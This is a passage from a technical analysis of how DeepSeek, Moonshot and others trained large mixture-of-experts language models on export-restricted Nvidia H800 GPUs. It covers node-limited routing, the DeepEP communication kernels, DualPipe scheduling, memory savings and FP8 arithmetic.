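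In another set of A800 tests, from *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism* (2025), a 12.1-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs reached about 47% MFU with a standard schedule when each layer was split across four GPUs, but only 32% when split across eight. Some of that loss probably comes from the smaller matrices rather than the links. The paper also reports tests on the H20, a later Nvidia export chip with much less computing power but faster links. On the H20, tensor parallelism's traffic took a much smaller share of the time, and the paper's method of hiding that traffic helped far less.

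Comparing whole training runs doesn't settle much about the effect of slower links. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives an MFU of about 42% on H100s with full NVLink, close to DeepSeek's figures for V3 on H800s. But Nemotron is a dense model, and DeepSeek measured V3 against the chip's BF16 peak while doing much of the work in the faster FP8. Still, the two results show that a developer could keep an H800 cluster about as busy as an H100 cluster, given a suitable model and enough engineering.

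The tests and the calculation suggest a loss of perhaps 5% to 30% for developers who used eight-way tensor parallelism on H800s, depending mainly on the width of the model and how much traffic the software could hide. The loss was smaller for developers who didn't use tensor parallelism. This fits the low demand for smuggled chips while Nvidia could still sell the H800 legally in China.

### Other developers' H800 clusters

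Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, also trained a leading model on H800s: Kimi K2, released in July 2025. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, over 50% more than V3, and uses about 32.6 billion for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Each of Moonshot's nodes had eight 400 Gb/s network connections, like DeepSeek's, but used RoCE, an Ethernet-based alternative to InfiniBand.

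Moonshot divided the work in nearly the same way. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) lists 16-way pipeline parallelism, 16-way expert parallelism and ZeRO-1 data parallelism, with no tensor parallelism. One copy of the model occupied 256 GPUs, and Moonshot could train on any multiple of that number without changing the setup. The weights and gradients took up about 6 terabytes. Together with everything else that had to stay in memory throughout training, they used about 30 GB of each GPU's 80 GB.

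The remaining GPU memory was too small for the activations. Moonshot recomputed some of them during the backward pass, stored others in FP8, and moved the rest to main memory, which was 2 terabytes per node. That traffic goes over PCIe, which Nvidia had left at full speed on the H800. It can interfere with data headed for the network, but in Moonshot's tests the GPUs could still overlap all the expert traffic with computation. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot solved its memory problem without putting more load on NVLink.

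Moonshot spread Kimi K2's experts over fewer GPUs than DeepSeek did for V3. It placed each layer's 384 experts on 16 GPUs in two nodes, whereas DeepSeek used 64 GPUs in eight. Kimi K2 does less computing in attention than V3, which leaves less time to hide the exchange of data between GPUs, so Moonshot wanted to keep that exchange short.

The report gives no figure for the cluster's efficiency, so Kimi K2 can't show how much time the slower links added to training. But it does show that DeepSeek's approach was not unique to its own engineers or software. Moonshot used H800s again for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, more than two years after Nvidia's legal sales of the chip to China ended. *Kimi K2.5*, Glenn Lockwood's notes on the model, quotes Moonshot describing a cluster with the same network speed and division of work as before.

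Some Chinese developers do use tensor parallelism. Baidu split each layer over four GPUs to train ERNIE 5.0, alongside 12-way pipeline and 64-way expert parallelism, according to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026). The calculation would favour a group of four on a chip with slow links, though Baidu's choice can't be treated as a result for the H800 in particular.

Moonshot has since gained access to a much larger cluster. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported in July 2026 that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba. Several of Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s, which have the full 900 GB/s NVLink. Alibaba denied providing H200s but declined to say which chips it had provided.

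## Sending tokens between servers over slow links

DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism, which took most of the load off the H800's slower NVLink. But V3's experts put a heavy load on InfiniBand. In each layer, the router chooses eight of 256 routed experts for each token, and these experts are stored 32 to a node across eight nodes. Without a further rule, a token's eight experts could be on any of those nodes.

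Let *t* be the time it takes to send one token over InfiniBand. In the worst case, a token's eight experts are on eight different nodes, and the transfers take 8*t*. One of those nodes may be the token's own, which saves a transfer, but the estimates below ignore this, as Zhao and colleagues do. With 4,096 tokens on each GPU, one round trip for every token takes about 1.8 milliseconds in total, so eight round trips take about 14 milliseconds in the forward pass of each mixture-of-experts layer.

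Developers with full-speed NVLink have the same problem. Nvidia's engineers report in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) that, before any optimization, exchanging tokens takes 40–60% of the time spent training V3 on H100s with the experts on 64 GPUs. The share falls to about 20% on the GB200 NVL72, a newer system that connects 72 GPUs by NVLink, so the tokens don't have to travel over InfiniBand.

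### Choosing nodes before experts

DeepSeek reduced the InfiniBand traffic in two ways. The first is to send each node only one copy of a token, however many of the token's experts are there. This doesn't change the model. If the router chose eight of the 256 experts at random, they would be on 5.3 nodes on average, so sharing copies would reduce the average total from 8*t* to 5.3*t*.

The other is node-limited routing, a rule that each token may go to at most four nodes. The router applies it in these steps:

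1. It gives each of the 256 experts a score between 0 and 1, called the affinity, for how well the expert suits the token.
2. For each node, it adds up the two highest affinities among the 32 experts there.
3. It keeps the four nodes with the highest sums and rules out the 128 experts on the other four.
4. It picks the eight experts with the highest affinities from the 128 that remain.

The two in the second step is the eight experts divided by the four nodes. Transfer time over InfiniBand now depends only on the number of nodes, so it is at most 4*t*, half the worst case without the limit, or about 7 milliseconds instead of 14. Compared with the random average of 5.3*t*, the limit saves about a quarter, so sharing copies probably accounts for more of the total saving than the limit does.

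The rule can keep a token from reaching its best expert. Suppose the two best experts on one node have affinities of 0.9 and 0.2, and the two best on another have 0.6 and 0.6. The second node has the higher sum, 1.2 against 1.1, so if the token can be sent to only one more of its four nodes, it can't use the expert with 0.9. Because DeepSeek trained V3 under the rule, the router and the experts could adapt to it. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek first tested how this routing affected accuracy in small models, but they give a figure only for the effect of FP8.

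Uneven traffic would also slow the exchange, since a layer can't finish before its busiest GPU does. DeepSeek therefore adds a bias to each expert's affinity when the router picks experts. After every training step, it lowers the bias by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raises it by the same amount for underused ones. The bias affects only which experts process a token, and the original affinities still determine how much each expert's result counts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the load stayed balanced enough throughout training that DeepSeek never had to drop tokens.

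DeepSeek had used a similar rule in V2, V3's 236-billion-parameter predecessor. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes that rule as limiting each token's candidate experts to those on a small number of GPUs. For V3, DeepSeek limited the number of nodes instead, so a token can use any number of GPUs within a node. This gives the router more experts to choose from but adds some NVLink traffic.

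### How much NVLink the exchange needs

DeepSeek forwards each token over NVLink as soon as it arrives over InfiniBand, so both links work at the same time and the exchange takes as long as the slower one.

NVLink can forward 160 ÷ 50 = 3.2 copies of a token within a node in the time InfiniBand takes to deliver one at 50 GB/s. A token sent to four nodes could therefore reach 4 × 3.2 = 12.8 experts, which DeepSeek rounds to 13, before NVLink became the bottleneck. V3 uses only eight experts per token. If they are spread evenly, at two per node, NVLink takes about 63% as long as InfiniBand.

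The table shows how the result depends on the number of nodes each token goes to. The times are for sending one token in FP8 to eight experts. The H100 column assumes that its NVLink also reaches 80% of its specification, or 360 GB/s.

| Nodes per token | InfiniBand (µs) | H800 NVLink (µs) | H100 NVLink (µs) | Slower link with H800s (µs) | Slower link with H100s (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.15 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
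| 4 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

With each token limited to four nodes, as DeepSeek chose, the exchange would have taken just as long on H100s. The H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth starts to matter only at two nodes per token, where the exchange takes about 25% longer than on H100s. DeepSeek could have shortened the exchange on its H800s by more than a third by choosing two nodes instead of four. It presumably chose four to give the router more choice, since two nodes hold only 64 of the 256 experts.

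NVLink could have been even slower. For each copy that arrives over InfiniBand at 50 GB/s, NVLink forwards two, so it has to achieve 100 GB/s. At 80% of the specification, that requires 125 GB/s one-way, or 250 GB/s counting both directions, and the H800 has 400 GB/s. Five of NVLink's separate 50 GB/s links would have been enough, whereas the H800 has eight and the H100 has 18. If InfiniBand achieves only 40 GB/s, as Zhao and colleagues assume, four links would be enough.

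The 600 GB/s limit in the October 2022 rule also counted PCIe. An H800 with 250 GB/s of NVLink would have totaled 378 GB/s, not much more than the V100's 332. The government would have had to set the limit below about 380 GB/s to slow this exchange by limiting NVLink alone. A limit just below that would have had little effect. With 200 GB/s of NVLink, for example, the exchange would have taken 25% longer than it did on DeepSeek's cluster.

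These figures assume even traffic and no other heavy use of NVLink. A dense model trained with tensor parallelism would not have this spare NVLink capacity.

Node-limited routing is better understood as a response to the slow network between nodes than as a way of fitting the model to the H800, which is how Zhao and colleagues present it. The export rule did not affect the network between nodes. The method works because NVLink is faster than InfiniBand, and that gap is more than twice as large on an H100, so DeepSeek would have had at least as much reason to use it there.

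### The programs that move the tokens

An InfiniBand card can read a GPU's memory without help, but it can't forward a token over NVLink or add up the results from several experts, so the GPUs in DeepSeek's cluster did both jobs. DeepSeek wrote its own kernels (programs that run on a GPU) for the dispatch and the combine, and set aside 20 of each H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs) to run them.

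The 20 SMs form ten pairs, called channels, and each channel handles its own share of the tokens. Within an SM, threads run in groups called warps. DeepSeek gives different warps different jobs, so that sending, forwarding and receiving can all go on at once. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026), a study of the Nvidia communication library on which DeepSeek built its kernels, traces the dispatch through the version of the code that DeepSeek later published:

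1. The GPUs first tell each other how many tokens to expect, for each GPU and each expert.
2. On the sending GPU, seven warps in the first SM of a channel put tokens into queues, one for each destination node. An eighth warp collects them into larger transfers and starts these on the InfiniBand card.
3. On the receiving GPU, eight warps in the second SM watch for arrivals. Each is responsible for one of the node's eight GPUs and copies the tokens meant for that GPU into an NVLink queue. Another warp tells the sender when there is room for more.
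4. On the GPU that holds the expert, eight more warps take the tokens out of the NVLink queues and place them where the expert will read them.

The combine step works in reverse, except that the forwarding warps also add together the results for the same token. While training V3, DeepSeek changed the number of warps assigned to each job as the load changed.

Grouping tokens into larger transfers saves time because each transfer has a fixed delay. In tests with 400 Gb/s network cards between newer B200 nodes, *Demystifying NVSHMEM* measured about 20 microseconds to send 512 bytes to another node and 22 microseconds to send 128 times as much. A 7 KB token takes only 0.14 microseconds to send at full speed, so a program that waited for each token to arrive before sending the next would leave the network card idle almost all the time.

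The kernels must also avoid interfering with the other 112 SMs, which are doing the model's arithmetic at the same time. All the SMs share a cache (a small, fast memory on the chip), and tokens passing through it can push out data that the arithmetic needs. DeepSeek reduced this interference by automatically tuning the size of the pieces it sends and by writing some instructions in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia GPUs that gives programmers more control than the usual tools.

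DeepSeek uses one of these PTX instructions in a way that Nvidia doesn't guarantee will work. The instruction reads data through a cache meant for values that don't change, even though other GPUs keep writing new ones. This could return outdated data, but DeepSeek found in tests that, with a particular setting, the results are correct on the H100's generation of chips and the reads are much faster. The published code lets users turn this off on other hardware.

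DeepSeek used 20 of each chip's 132 SMs, about 15%, for this communication. If arithmetic alone limited the speed of training, losing those SMs would make it take about 18% longer. Nvidia's engineers found a similar effect when they trained V3 using DeepSeek's kernels with 20 SMs, as matrix multiplication lost roughly 20% of its efficiency. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes this use of SMs as inefficient, because an SM's matrix multiplication units sit idle while it handles communication, and recommends that chip makers build separate hardware for the job.

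An H100 cluster with full-speed NVLink and the same InfiniBand network would still have to forward tokens between the two and add up the results.

### The public release

DeepSeek released these kernels in February 2025 in a library called *DeepEP*. Most of it is under the MIT licence, so other developers can use and change it freely. In DeepSeek's own tests on H800s, *DeepEP* reaches 153 GB/s for the dispatch within one node, close to the 160 GB/s that NVLink can achieve. With 64 GPUs in eight nodes and V3's limit of four nodes per token, it reaches 51 GB/s over InfiniBand. That is slightly more than the network card's 50 GB/s, probably because the figure counts some tokens that never leave their node. These speeds are so close to the hardware's limits that DeepSeek could make the exchange much faster only by sending less data.

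These results include improvements from the Chinese technology company Tencent. TechNode's *DeepSeek credits Tencent for major performance boost in open source framework DeepEP* (2025) reports performance gains of 30% on InfiniBand and 100% on RoCE, the type of network Moonshot used for Kimi K2. Tencent's engineers had found that the software underused network cards with two ports and lost time waiting for the server's main processor.

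Other developers soon adopted the design. Finn writes in *Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel* that DeepEP set the modern form of such programs. Nvidia supports DeepEP in its training software, Megatron Core, and has written an alternative, HybridEP, that also sends one copy to each node and forwards it from there. On 64 H100s, Nvidia measured 4.6 milliseconds for a dispatch with HybridEP and 9.2 with a standard all-to-all. Not all of that gain comes from sending one copy to each node, since HybridEP is also about twice as fast within a single eight-GPU node.

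DeepSeek has since reduced the number of SMs the exchange needs. For training like V3's, the second version of *DeepEP* uses four to six, compared with 24 in the first public version, and is at least as fast. That would be 3–5% of an H800. Most of the 15% of the chip that DeepSeek gave up in training V3 was therefore due to its early software, and a developer with the same chips could now avoid that loss.

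### Why V4 could drop the limit

DeepSeek removed the limit on nodes in its next generation of models. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company says it redesigned how it divides the work to keep training efficient without the limit. It doesn't say why it removed the limit, but one likely benefit is that tokens can again go to their best experts on any node.

The limit is less necessary for the new model. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 384 routed experts per layer but uses only six for each token, compared with V3's eight. If DeepSeek spread the experts over eight nodes, as it did for V3, six chosen at random would be on 4.4 nodes on average. InfiniBand traffic would then be about 10% higher than with four nodes per token, whereas removing the limit for V3 would have increased traffic by about a third.

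V4-Pro's experts also do 50% more arithmetic than V3's for the same amount of data, because their inner width is 3,072 instead of 2,048. This gives other tokens more time to arrive while the GPU is computing.

To use that time, DeepSeek combined the exchange and the experts' arithmetic in a single kernel. The kernel divides the experts into small groups, called waves. Once all the tokens for one wave have arrived, the GPU starts computing with those experts while tokens for the next wave arrive and the results of the previous one are sent back. In V3, the dispatch and the combine ran separately from the arithmetic, and DeepSeek relied on DualPipe, a training schedule that overlaps them with the computing for a different batch. DeepSeek has kept an adjusted version of DualPipe for V4.

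The company reports that the new kernel runs typical inference work 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions that run the steps separately, and up to 1.96 times as fast where short delays matter most. It tested the kernel on Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, and published the Nvidia version as MegaMoE. The speedups are for inference, so they don't show how well training works without the node limit.

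DeepSeek also derives how fast the links must be for the arithmetic to hide the exchange completely. Let *h* be the width of the model and *d* the inner width of an expert. An expert has three matrices of *h* × *d* parameters, and each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes 6*hd* operations. Sending the token in FP8 and returning the result in BF16 takes 3*h* bytes. The arithmetic takes at least as long as the transfers if:

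- operations per second ÷ bytes per second ≤ 6*hd* ÷ 3*h* = 2*d*

For V4-Pro, the threshold 2*d* is 6,144 operations per byte. Once links are fast enough to meet it, making them faster brings little benefit, and DeepSeek advises chip makers to aim for that balance. V3's experts are narrower and have a threshold of only 4,096, so they would need links 50% faster.

The H800's peak speed in FP8 is about 1,979 trillion operations per second. It can therefore do almost 40,000 operations in the time InfiniBand, at 50 GB/s, takes to send one byte. That is more than six times V4-Pro's threshold. Sharing copies within a node would lower the figure somewhat, but it would still be well above the threshold. A cluster like the one DeepSeek used for V3 would still need to overlap the rest of the exchange with other computing, such as attention.

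If every expert could be reached over NVLink, the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth would matter again. At its specified speeds, the H100 can perform about 4,400 operations for each byte it sends over NVLink, which meets V4-Pro's condition. The H800 can perform about 9,900, which is too many. But GPUs rarely reach their peak speed. At half that speed and the 160 GB/s that DeepSeek achieved over NVLink, the H800 would perform about 6,200 operations per byte, almost exactly the threshold.

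## Hiding communication behind computation

Even with node-limited routing and fast kernels, V3's experts generated a lot of traffic between nodes. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1 to 1. If every GPU had stopped computing during each exchange, a training step would have taken roughly twice as long as the arithmetic alone.

DeepSeek avoided most of that waiting by giving each GPU two batches of text at once. The GPU computes for one batch while data for the other is travelling. DeepSeek calls this schedule DualPipe. It is a form of pipeline parallelism, so it also has to deal with the idle time that every pipeline has.

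### Idle time in a pipeline

In a hypothetical setup, four GPUs in a row each hold a quarter of a model's layers, and together they process eight micro-batches. Each micro-batch takes one unit of time per GPU in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

GPU 4 can't start until the first micro-batch has passed through the other three, so it waits three units. It then works for 24 units without a break, alternating between forward and backward passes. When it finishes, the last gradients still have to go back through GPUs 3, 2 and 1, which takes another six units. GPU 4 is idle for nine units in total, and so is every other GPU, though at different times. GPU 1 waits mostly early on, between sending the fourth micro-batch and receiving the gradients of the first.

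This schedule is called 1F1B, for "one forward, one backward". An older schedule, GPipe, runs all the forward passes before any backward pass, so each GPU must store the activations of every micro-batch. With 1F1B, a GPU stores at most as many sets of activations as there are stages. *Scaling Deep Learning Training with MPMD Pipeline Parallelism* (2024) estimates that this can cut activation memory by a factor of two to three.

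A later method reduces the idle time by splitting the backward pass in two. The input part computes the gradients that the previous stage needs. The weight part computes the gradients for the stage's own parameters, which the optimizer doesn't need until the end of the step. A GPU can do the input part first, send the result on, and leave the weight part until it would otherwise be idle. Sea AI Lab's *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2025) describes this method and reports training speedups of up to 30%.

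### How DualPipe pairs the work

A chunk is the work that one stage does on one micro-batch, which in V3 covers about four layers. DeepSeek divides this work into attention, dispatch, expert computation and combine. Each step needs the previous step's result, so a GPU with a single micro-batch has almost nothing to compute while its tokens are travelling. The backward pass goes through the same steps in reverse, with gradients instead of tokens. DeepSeek also splits the attention and expert computation in this pass into input and weight parts.

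DualPipe pairs the forward chunk of one micro-batch with the backward chunk of another. Neither needs the other's results, so the GPU can switch between them. In simplified form, the pair repeats this cycle for each layer:

| The GPU computes | Meanwhile, the links carry |
|---|---|
| Backward: experts, input part | Forward: tokens to their experts |
| Backward: experts, weight part; then forward: experts | Backward: gradients from the experts to the tokens' home GPUs |
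| Backward: attention, input part | Forward: results from the experts |
| Backward: attention, weight part; then forward: attention of the next layer | Backward: gradients to the experts of the layer before |

The second row shows that once the input part is finished and gradients can leave the experts, the GPU can compute the weight part while they travel. The messages between pipeline stages also fit into the cycle. DeepSeek manually adjusted how the GPU's SMs were divided between communication and arithmetic.

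Nvidia's engineers considered pairing two forward chunks instead, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*. That doubles peak activation memory and hides less communication, because a forward pass does only about half as much computing as a backward pass.

The "dual" in DualPipe refers to micro-batches entering the pipeline from both ends. With 16 stages, the first GPU holds stage 1 for micro-batches going one way and stage 16 for those going the other way. The second GPU holds stages 2 and 15, and so on. The GPUs in the middle wait longest for their first micro-batch, which has to pass through seven other GPUs, compared with 15 for the last GPU in an ordinary pipeline.

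### The three bubble formulas

DeepSeek compares DualPipe with 1F1B and ZB1P, a version of the zero-bubble method. In the formulas, *p* is the number of stages, *F* the time for a forward chunk, *B* the time for a full backward chunk, *W* the time for the part of the backward chunk that computes weight gradients, and *F&B* the time for a forward and a backward chunk that overlap. The worked figures use 16 stages with *F* = 1, *B* = 2, *W* = 1 and *F&B* = 3.

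| Schedule | Idle time per GPU | Worked out | Copies of the parameters | Sets of activations stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (*p* − 1)(*F* + *B*) | 15 × 3 = 45 | 1 | 16 |
| ZB1P | (*p* − 1)(*F* + *B* − 2*W*) | 15 × 1 = 15 | 1 | 16 |
| DualPipe | (*p*/2 − 1)(*F&B* + *B* − 3*W*) | 7 × 2 = 14 | 2 | 17 |

DualPipe has far less idle time than 1F1B but only one unit less than ZB1P. Even that small difference depends on the overlapped forward and backward chunks taking no longer together than they would separately. If they took 5% longer, DualPipe's idle time would rise to just over 15 units.

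One unit is also a very small part of the step. DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs formed 128 pipelines of 16, so each pipeline processed 120 of the 15,360 sequences in a step. If each micro-batch was a single sequence, every GPU had 120 × 3 = 360 units of computation. At a 1-to-1 ratio of computation to communication, communication would have added up to another 360 units without overlap. DualPipe's advantage over the zero-bubble method therefore came almost entirely from hiding communication.

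### What overlap saved in practice

Zhao and colleagues give a breakdown of one V3 training step, which took 19.9 seconds:

- **overlapped pairs:** 13.95 seconds, or 70%
- **unpaired forward and backward work:** 3.6 seconds, or 18%
- **idle time:** 2.06 seconds, or 10%
- **optimizer:** 0.29 seconds, or 1.5%

Most of the unpaired work falls near the start and end of the step, when a GPU has only forward or only backward chunks available and can't hide their traffic. The idle time is well above the 4% calculated from 14 units out of 374, probably partly because unpaired chunks take longer when their communication isn't hidden.

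These figures also make it possible to check how much time overlap saved. In each step, a GPU had to exchange about 1.8 million tokens, counting a token once for every layer with experts. If each token went to four other nodes and back in both the forward and the backward pass, the GPU had to send about 306 GB over InfiniBand. That takes 6.1 seconds at 50 GB/s or 7.7 seconds at 40 GB/s. Without overlap, the step would then have taken 26 to 28 seconds, 30–40% longer than it did rather than twice as long.

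DeepSeek doesn't explain how it arrived at the 1-to-1 ratio of computation to communication, which may describe only the forward pass. The backward pass does twice as much computation for the same amount of communication, so the overall ratio would then be 3 to 2, and communication would take up 40% of a training step if none of it were hidden. Nvidia's engineers found a share of 30–40% when they trained V3 on H100s, even with optimized exchange software, and reduced it to under 5% with a method like DualPipe's.

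These estimates suggest that overlap saved 25% to 40% of the time a V3 training step would otherwise have taken. The net gain was smaller because the 20 SMs that DeepSeek reserved for communication could have helped with the arithmetic between exchanges.

### Where overlap fails

Overlap can fully hide communication only if the communication takes no longer than the computing. The table sets the computing time at 1 and assumes perfect overlap.

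| Communication time | Total without overlap | Total with overlap | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 33% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 20% |

Slower links don't slow training as long as communication takes less time than computing. Once communication takes longer, any further cut in link speed slows training in proportion, and better scheduling can't recover the time.

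How close V3 was to this point depends on which estimate is right. If computation and communication took equal time, DeepSeek had no margin, and a network half as fast would have doubled the time for each overlapped pair. If communication took only 6 to 8 seconds per step, the network could have been about half as fast without slowing the computation. In either case, the limit was InfiniBand, not the H800's reduced NVLink.

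DeepSeek says it can keep hiding nearly all communication behind computation in larger models, as long as the ratio of computation to communication stays constant. Faster chips make this harder unless the network also speeds up.

The all-reduce of gradients across copies of the model can also interfere with the expert traffic, because both use the same network. According to the University of Washington's *Introducing Piper* (2026), a post about a new training system, running both exchanges at once makes them compete for bandwidth, while running them one after the other can delay work that depends on them. Splitting the all-reduce into smaller pieces reduces the interference, but small transfers are less efficient.

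Power also limits the gain from overlapping communication with computation. While developing the combined kernel for *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek found that keeping arithmetic, memory and network busy at once can push a chip to its power limit, and the chip then slows down.

### Fitting V3 into memory

DualPipe's main drawback is that each GPU holds two stages instead of one, so the pipeline stores two copies of the model's parameters. DeepSeek says this doesn't increase memory use much, because it spread the experts over so many GPUs.

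The size of the model's parts supports this to some extent. The routed experts account for about 654 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. The 16-way pipeline and 64-way expert parallelism divide them over 1,024 GPUs, or about 0.64 billion per GPU. Only the pipeline divides the other 17 billion, which adds about 1.1 billion per GPU. At two bytes per weight and four per gradient, one copy of a GPU's share takes up about 10 GB and two take up 20 GB. Without expert parallelism, one copy of a single pipeline stage would need about 250 GB, more than three times the memory of an H800.

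The second copy thus used about an eighth of each GPU's 80 GB. DeepSeek could afford this without tensor parallelism, which was costly on the H800's links, because it saved memory elsewhere:

- **Optimizer:** DeepSeek stored the optimizer's two running averages in 16 bits instead of 32, which cut its needs from 12 bytes per parameter to eight. ZeRO-1 then divided these numbers among the GPUs. Spread evenly over the cluster, they come to about 2.6 GB per GPU.
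- **Recomputation:** DeepSeek recomputed some activations in the backward pass, choosing those that take up a lot of space but are cheap to compute.
- **Parameter averages:** DeepSeek also kept a running average of the model's parameters, which it used to estimate how well the model would perform later in training. It stored this average in the servers' main memory and updated it in the background after each step.
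- **Shared embeddings:** V3 has an extra module that learns to predict the token after next. The module uses the same embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and the same output layer as the main model.

Recomputation probably saved the most memory. V3's attention first compresses each token's data into about 2,100 numbers and then expands it to about 57,000. DeepSeek stored only the compressed version and repeated the expansion when needed, which saved about 110 KB per token in every layer. With 17 sets of activations in memory and 4,096 tokens in each, the saving was about 29 GB per GPU, more than a third of its memory. Repeating the expansion adds only about 3% to the arithmetic. DeepSeek also recomputed RMSNorm, a simple rescaling step that occurs throughout the model.

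DualPipe puts the first and last stages of the model on the same GPU, whereas an ordinary pipeline puts them on different ones. The first stage holds the embedding table and the last holds the output layer, so the multi-token prediction module can share the main model's parameters and gradients for both. The table and the output layer each have about 0.9 billion parameters, so a duplicate would have taken up about 5.5 GB.

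### Simpler schedules since V3

DeepSeek published DualPipe's code in February 2025. Within days, *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the second copy of the parameters was unnecessary. DualPipe's schedule has two mirrored halves, so the first and last GPUs, for example, hold the same two stages and do the same work at the same times. A V-shaped schedule can therefore drop half of the GPUs and send every micro-batch down the remaining row and back.

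To use all 16 GPUs in this way, a developer divides the model into 32 stages of half the size. Each GPU still holds one stage from the front of the model and one from the back, but there is only one copy of the parameters. With the same numbers as before, the idle time is 15 units instead of 14, and each GPU stores 16.5 sets of activations instead of 17. The messages between stages double, but in V3 they were only about 5% as large as the expert traffic. With this schedule, V3 could have saved about 10 GB per GPU with almost no loss of speed. DeepSeek added the schedule to its code as DualPipeV.

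Like DualPipe, earlier two-way pipelines had the drawback of keeping two sets of weights on each device. *BitPipe* (2024) notes this about both its own schedule and an older one, Chimera.

Qi and colleagues also found that some of DualPipe's idle time comes from pairing forward and backward chunks. If there is no expert traffic to hide, a developer could separate the chunks and remove nearly all the idle time.

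Nvidia's engineers get a similar overlap from ordinary 1F1B, which already alternates between forward and backward chunks. They run one extra micro-batch at the start so that neighbouring chunks always belong to different micro-batches. Communication in the first forward pass and the last backward pass is still not hidden. In their comparison, this method was faster than DualPipeV when each GPU held many small stages, but the difference shrank with longer pipelines and more micro-batches. Moonshot chose the same kind of schedule for Kimi K2.5. According to the technical report quoted in *Kimi K2.5*, expert traffic overlaps with computation under interleaved 1F1B, in which each GPU holds several smaller stages.

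The gains from overlap also depend on the software. *Piper* (2026), the paper on the University of Washington's system, tested DualPipeV on models much smaller than V3. On a 1-billion-parameter model, DualPipeV was 13% faster than 1F1B in Piper but only 3% faster in TorchTitan, another training program. The researchers think TorchTitan was unintentionally running some of the work in sequence instead of in parallel. On a 9-billion-parameter model, Piper's DualPipeV was 10% faster than Piper's interleaved 1F1B and 6% faster than Nvidia's.

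DeepSeek adjusted DualPipe for V4, whose new connections between layers pass more data between pipeline stages and require some computation of their own. After DeepSeek overlapped part of this work and recomputed some activations to save memory, the connections added 6.7% to the time of an overlapped pipeline stage.

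## Savings that would have helped on any chip

V3's sparse experts, 8-bit arithmetic and compressed attention mainly save computation and memory. The H800 matches the H100 in both, so these techniques would have saved about as much on an H100. Popular accounts of V3 often group them with DualPipe, which hides traffic between GPUs, and node-limited routing, which reduces it, as if DeepSeek had developed all five to get around the export rule.

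### Fewer operations per token

Zhao and colleagues calculate that training Llama 3.1 405B takes almost ten times as many operations per token as training V3, 2,448 billion against 250 billion. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, at six operations per parameter, which accounts for 222 billion of its total. The rest come from attention, which compares tokens with each other.

The gap is smaller when V3 is compared with Qwen2.5 72B, a smaller dense model from Alibaba, instead of Llama. Zhao and colleagues give 394 billion operations for Qwen, and V3 uses only 37% fewer. In DeepSeek's tests, V3's base model outperformed both, but differences in training data and methods may explain part of its lead.

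The comparison also counts only arithmetic. V3 needs memory for 66% more parameters than Llama, and its experts add traffic. Sparse models use GPUs less efficiently, too. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for Llama 405B but less than 50% for V3. Each expert receives only some of the tokens, so its multiplications are small, and the GPU has to start many more programs. Sorting tokens by expert adds about 9% to the time for a layer, even after optimization.

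Most of the saving still carried over into training time. DeepSeek's cluster processed about 273 billion tokens a day, or 1,540 per second on each GPU. At 250 billion operations per token, each GPU performed 385 trillion operations per second, or 39% of the H800's BF16 peak. Nvidia reached about 42% with its dense model Nemotron-4 340B on H100s. At 42% of peak, Llama 3.1 405B would need 5.9 milliseconds of GPU time per token, whereas V3 needed 0.65, about a ninth as much. V3's lead would have been smaller without FP8.

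The idea of sparse experts dates from the early 1990s, and Google had used it for a model with more than a trillion parameters before the export rule existed. Sparse experts would also be an odd response to slow links, because they add traffic. They happened to suit the H800, though, because they made it easier to train without tensor parallelism.

### Training in 8 bits

FP8 saves time and memory, but its precision is low. DeepSeek used a version called E4M3, which has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent (the rough size of the number) and three for the digits. Between 1 and 2, it can represent only values spaced 0.125 apart, and its largest value is 448.

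To fit a matrix into this range, developers usually scale all its numbers so that the largest becomes 448. A single outlier can then cause many of the other numbers to round to zero. Suppose one number is 4,480 and most of the others are about 0.005. Scaling divides them all by ten, so most become about 0.0005. These round to zero because they are closer to zero than to the smallest positive FP8 value, about 0.002.

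DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its own group. It grouped activations into 1×128 tiles, each holding 128 of the 7,168 numbers that represent one token, and weights into 128×128 blocks.

Another problem is that Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800, lose precision when they multiply matrices in FP8. Each number in the result is a sum of products, often thousands of them, but the Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices, keep only about 14 bits of the running total. Once the total passes 4,096, it can change only in steps of 0.5, and the chip cuts off anything smaller. With a 32-bit total, the steps would be about 0.0005. In DeepSeek's test with random matrices and sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%.

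DeepSeek reduced this error by regularly moving the partial sums out of the Tensor Cores:

1. The GPU finds the largest absolute value in each tile or block, scales the numbers to match, and converts them to FP8.
2. The Tensor Cores multiply 128 pairs of numbers and add up the products.
3. The GPU copies this partial sum to its ordinary arithmetic units, which undo the scaling and add the result to a 32-bit total.
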